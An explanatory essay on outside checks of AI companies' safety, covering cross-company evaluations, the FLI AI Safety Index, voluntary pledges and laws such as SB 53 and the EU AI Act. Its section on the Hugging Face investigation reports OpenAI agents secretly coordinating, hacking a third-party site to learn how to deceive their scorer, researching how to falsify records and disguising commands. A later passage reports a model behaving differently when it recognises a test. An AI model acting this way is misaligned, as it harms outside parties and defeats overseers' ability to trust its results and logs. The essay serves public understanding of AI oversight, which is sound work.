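Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help simulated users with tasks such as drug synthesis and planning attacks. OpenAI found that Claude followed its developers' instructions well when users tried to override them, but was easier to trick with some kinds of jailbreak than OpenAI's reasoning models. In a test of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer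 up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

Rivals have a motive to find each other's faults, which makes Anthropic's praise for o3 more believable than praise from OpenAI would have been. They also have the skill and computing power to test properly. But both companies had reasons to be polite, since each was about to have its own models tested by the other. The tests covered models already on sale, and neither company could see how the other had trained its models or what it was using internally. The results were mostly comparative, so they did not show whether either company's models were safe enough.

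### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in software and retrieve a hidden code as proof.

Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

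METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also researched how to falsify their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands, though only on a small scale.

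Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but it invited them back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, far more than three people could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable".

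OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover, and it left out earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for preventing another attack. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack or has fixed the problem. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public version of the report, while the private version had more than a hundred.

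METR also acknowledged that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It said this concern had affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. American air-crash investigators have less reason to worry about losing access because they don't need an airline's permission to investigate.

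OpenAI didn't have to give outside reviewers access, and the report is embarrassing enough to the company that it can hardly be a whitewash. In October METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents. According to The Decoder, METR now wants all companies to log such incidents and have the worst investigated further, ideally by independent researchers.

### The AI Safety Index

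The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to compare AI companies on safety. The institute gathers public documents and companies' answers to a survey, and a panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The Summer 2026 edition covered nine companies and used 37 indicators.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
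|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | F |

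The three companies whose founders talked about safety at the start ranked highest, though the institute did not grade Safe Superintelligence. Wealth doesn't explain this ranking, because Meta and xAI can also afford safety teams. The founders' concerns may well have had a lasting effect on how these companies behave.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is narrower than it looks from the overall grades. The two companies have the same grades for risk assessment and for existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could escape human control. Anthropic is ahead mainly because it has better governance and publishes more. Openness is valuable, but rewarding it means that a company that disclosed a serious lapse could score better than one that hid a similar lapse, or one that had no lapse and published nothing.

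Anthropic's score in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* barely changed after the company decided in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. It was 2.64 in the 2025 index and 2.66 a year later. The institute changed its indicators in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, and improvements elsewhere may have offset the dropped promise.

The institute also campaigns for limits on AI development. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 it promoted a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. In November 2026, four months after the panel gave Anthropic the best grade, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called Anthropic the guiltiest of all the AI companies. He was talking about recursive self-improvement, and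 the panel graded much more than that, but it is odd that the same organisation published both judgements.

An institute that wants superintelligence banned has an incentive to make the whole industry look bad, and it chooses the indicators and the reviewers. But it has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, so the ranking of the companies is easier to trust than the grades themselves.

A company can be safer than its rivals without being safe enough. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model works. Anthropic's first place is evidence that it is more careful than its competitors. But its D+ for existential safety was the best grade in that area, which means the panel did not consider any of the nine companies close to ready for the danger that their founders or critics fear most.

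### Promises and test reports

In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept the promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangers and protecting them from theft. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

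A company can score low on this scale even if it kept its promise, because it may not have published the evidence. Companies also have good reasons to disclose little about security. Still, the public can't rely much on a promise that nobody can check.

Safety reports can also come too late. In March 2025 Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before it published a report on the model's safety. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit the year before. Google replied that it was keeping them.

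According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers for the 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Studies that check whether companies keep their promises can miss such changes, because a company can no longer break a promise it has dropped.

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, examined reports of model tests from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He found that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous abilities. The models often did well on tests of biology and hacking, and the companies usually failed to explain why these results were not worrying. He also thought the companies had not tried hard enough to bring out what their models could do,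 and had published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

Seventeen months later, Mowshowitz makes much the same complaint about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic now gives more detailed reasons, describing the model's specific weaknesses, but it still hasn't named a result that would change its mind.

The same system card gives little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved if it had not been aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, Anthropic's readings of the model's internal state linked a choice it made to signs that it was treating the situation as a test. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Anthropic published these numbers voluntarily, which many companies would not have done. But if the model behaves better when it detects a test, the audit makes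 it look safer than it is, and readers can't tell by how much.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to disclose their use of outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any. A developer must explain in its safety framework how it uses such assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outsiders were involved, but it could comply by stating that none were. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger law than the one that passed.

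The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This should discourage companies from lying about test results. The law would be much harder to use against a company that interprets ambiguous results honestly but too confidently.

Developers also choose what goes into the frameworks that the law binds them to. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, complained that this framework was weaker than the main policy and had no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. The omission is important because internal use is where METR's staff found the acceleration in AI research.

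The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the most capable models. A company can skip the outside test if the new model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly for qualified evaluators and found none. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused to sign.

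Both exceptions leave room for judgement. It is the company that initially argues that its new model resembles an old one, and very few organisations are qualified to test a frontier model for biological or cyber dangers. METR could not, on its own, review every release from every signatory in the detail it managed at Anthropic.

The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, all without the company's consent. But the Act mainly applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is poorly suited to examining a system that exists only inside a laboratory in San Francisco. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had one such system, which it called Model 2 and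 had no plans to release.

Outside Europe, reviewers still depend almost entirely on the companies' permission. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI by agreement, and each company kept the right to remove non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all volunteered for the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic has promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as its employees, which should improve matters, and METR expects better terms in future. But Anthropic could change that promise, as it changed its promise to pause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report, and he thinks it should at least do so for the next one.
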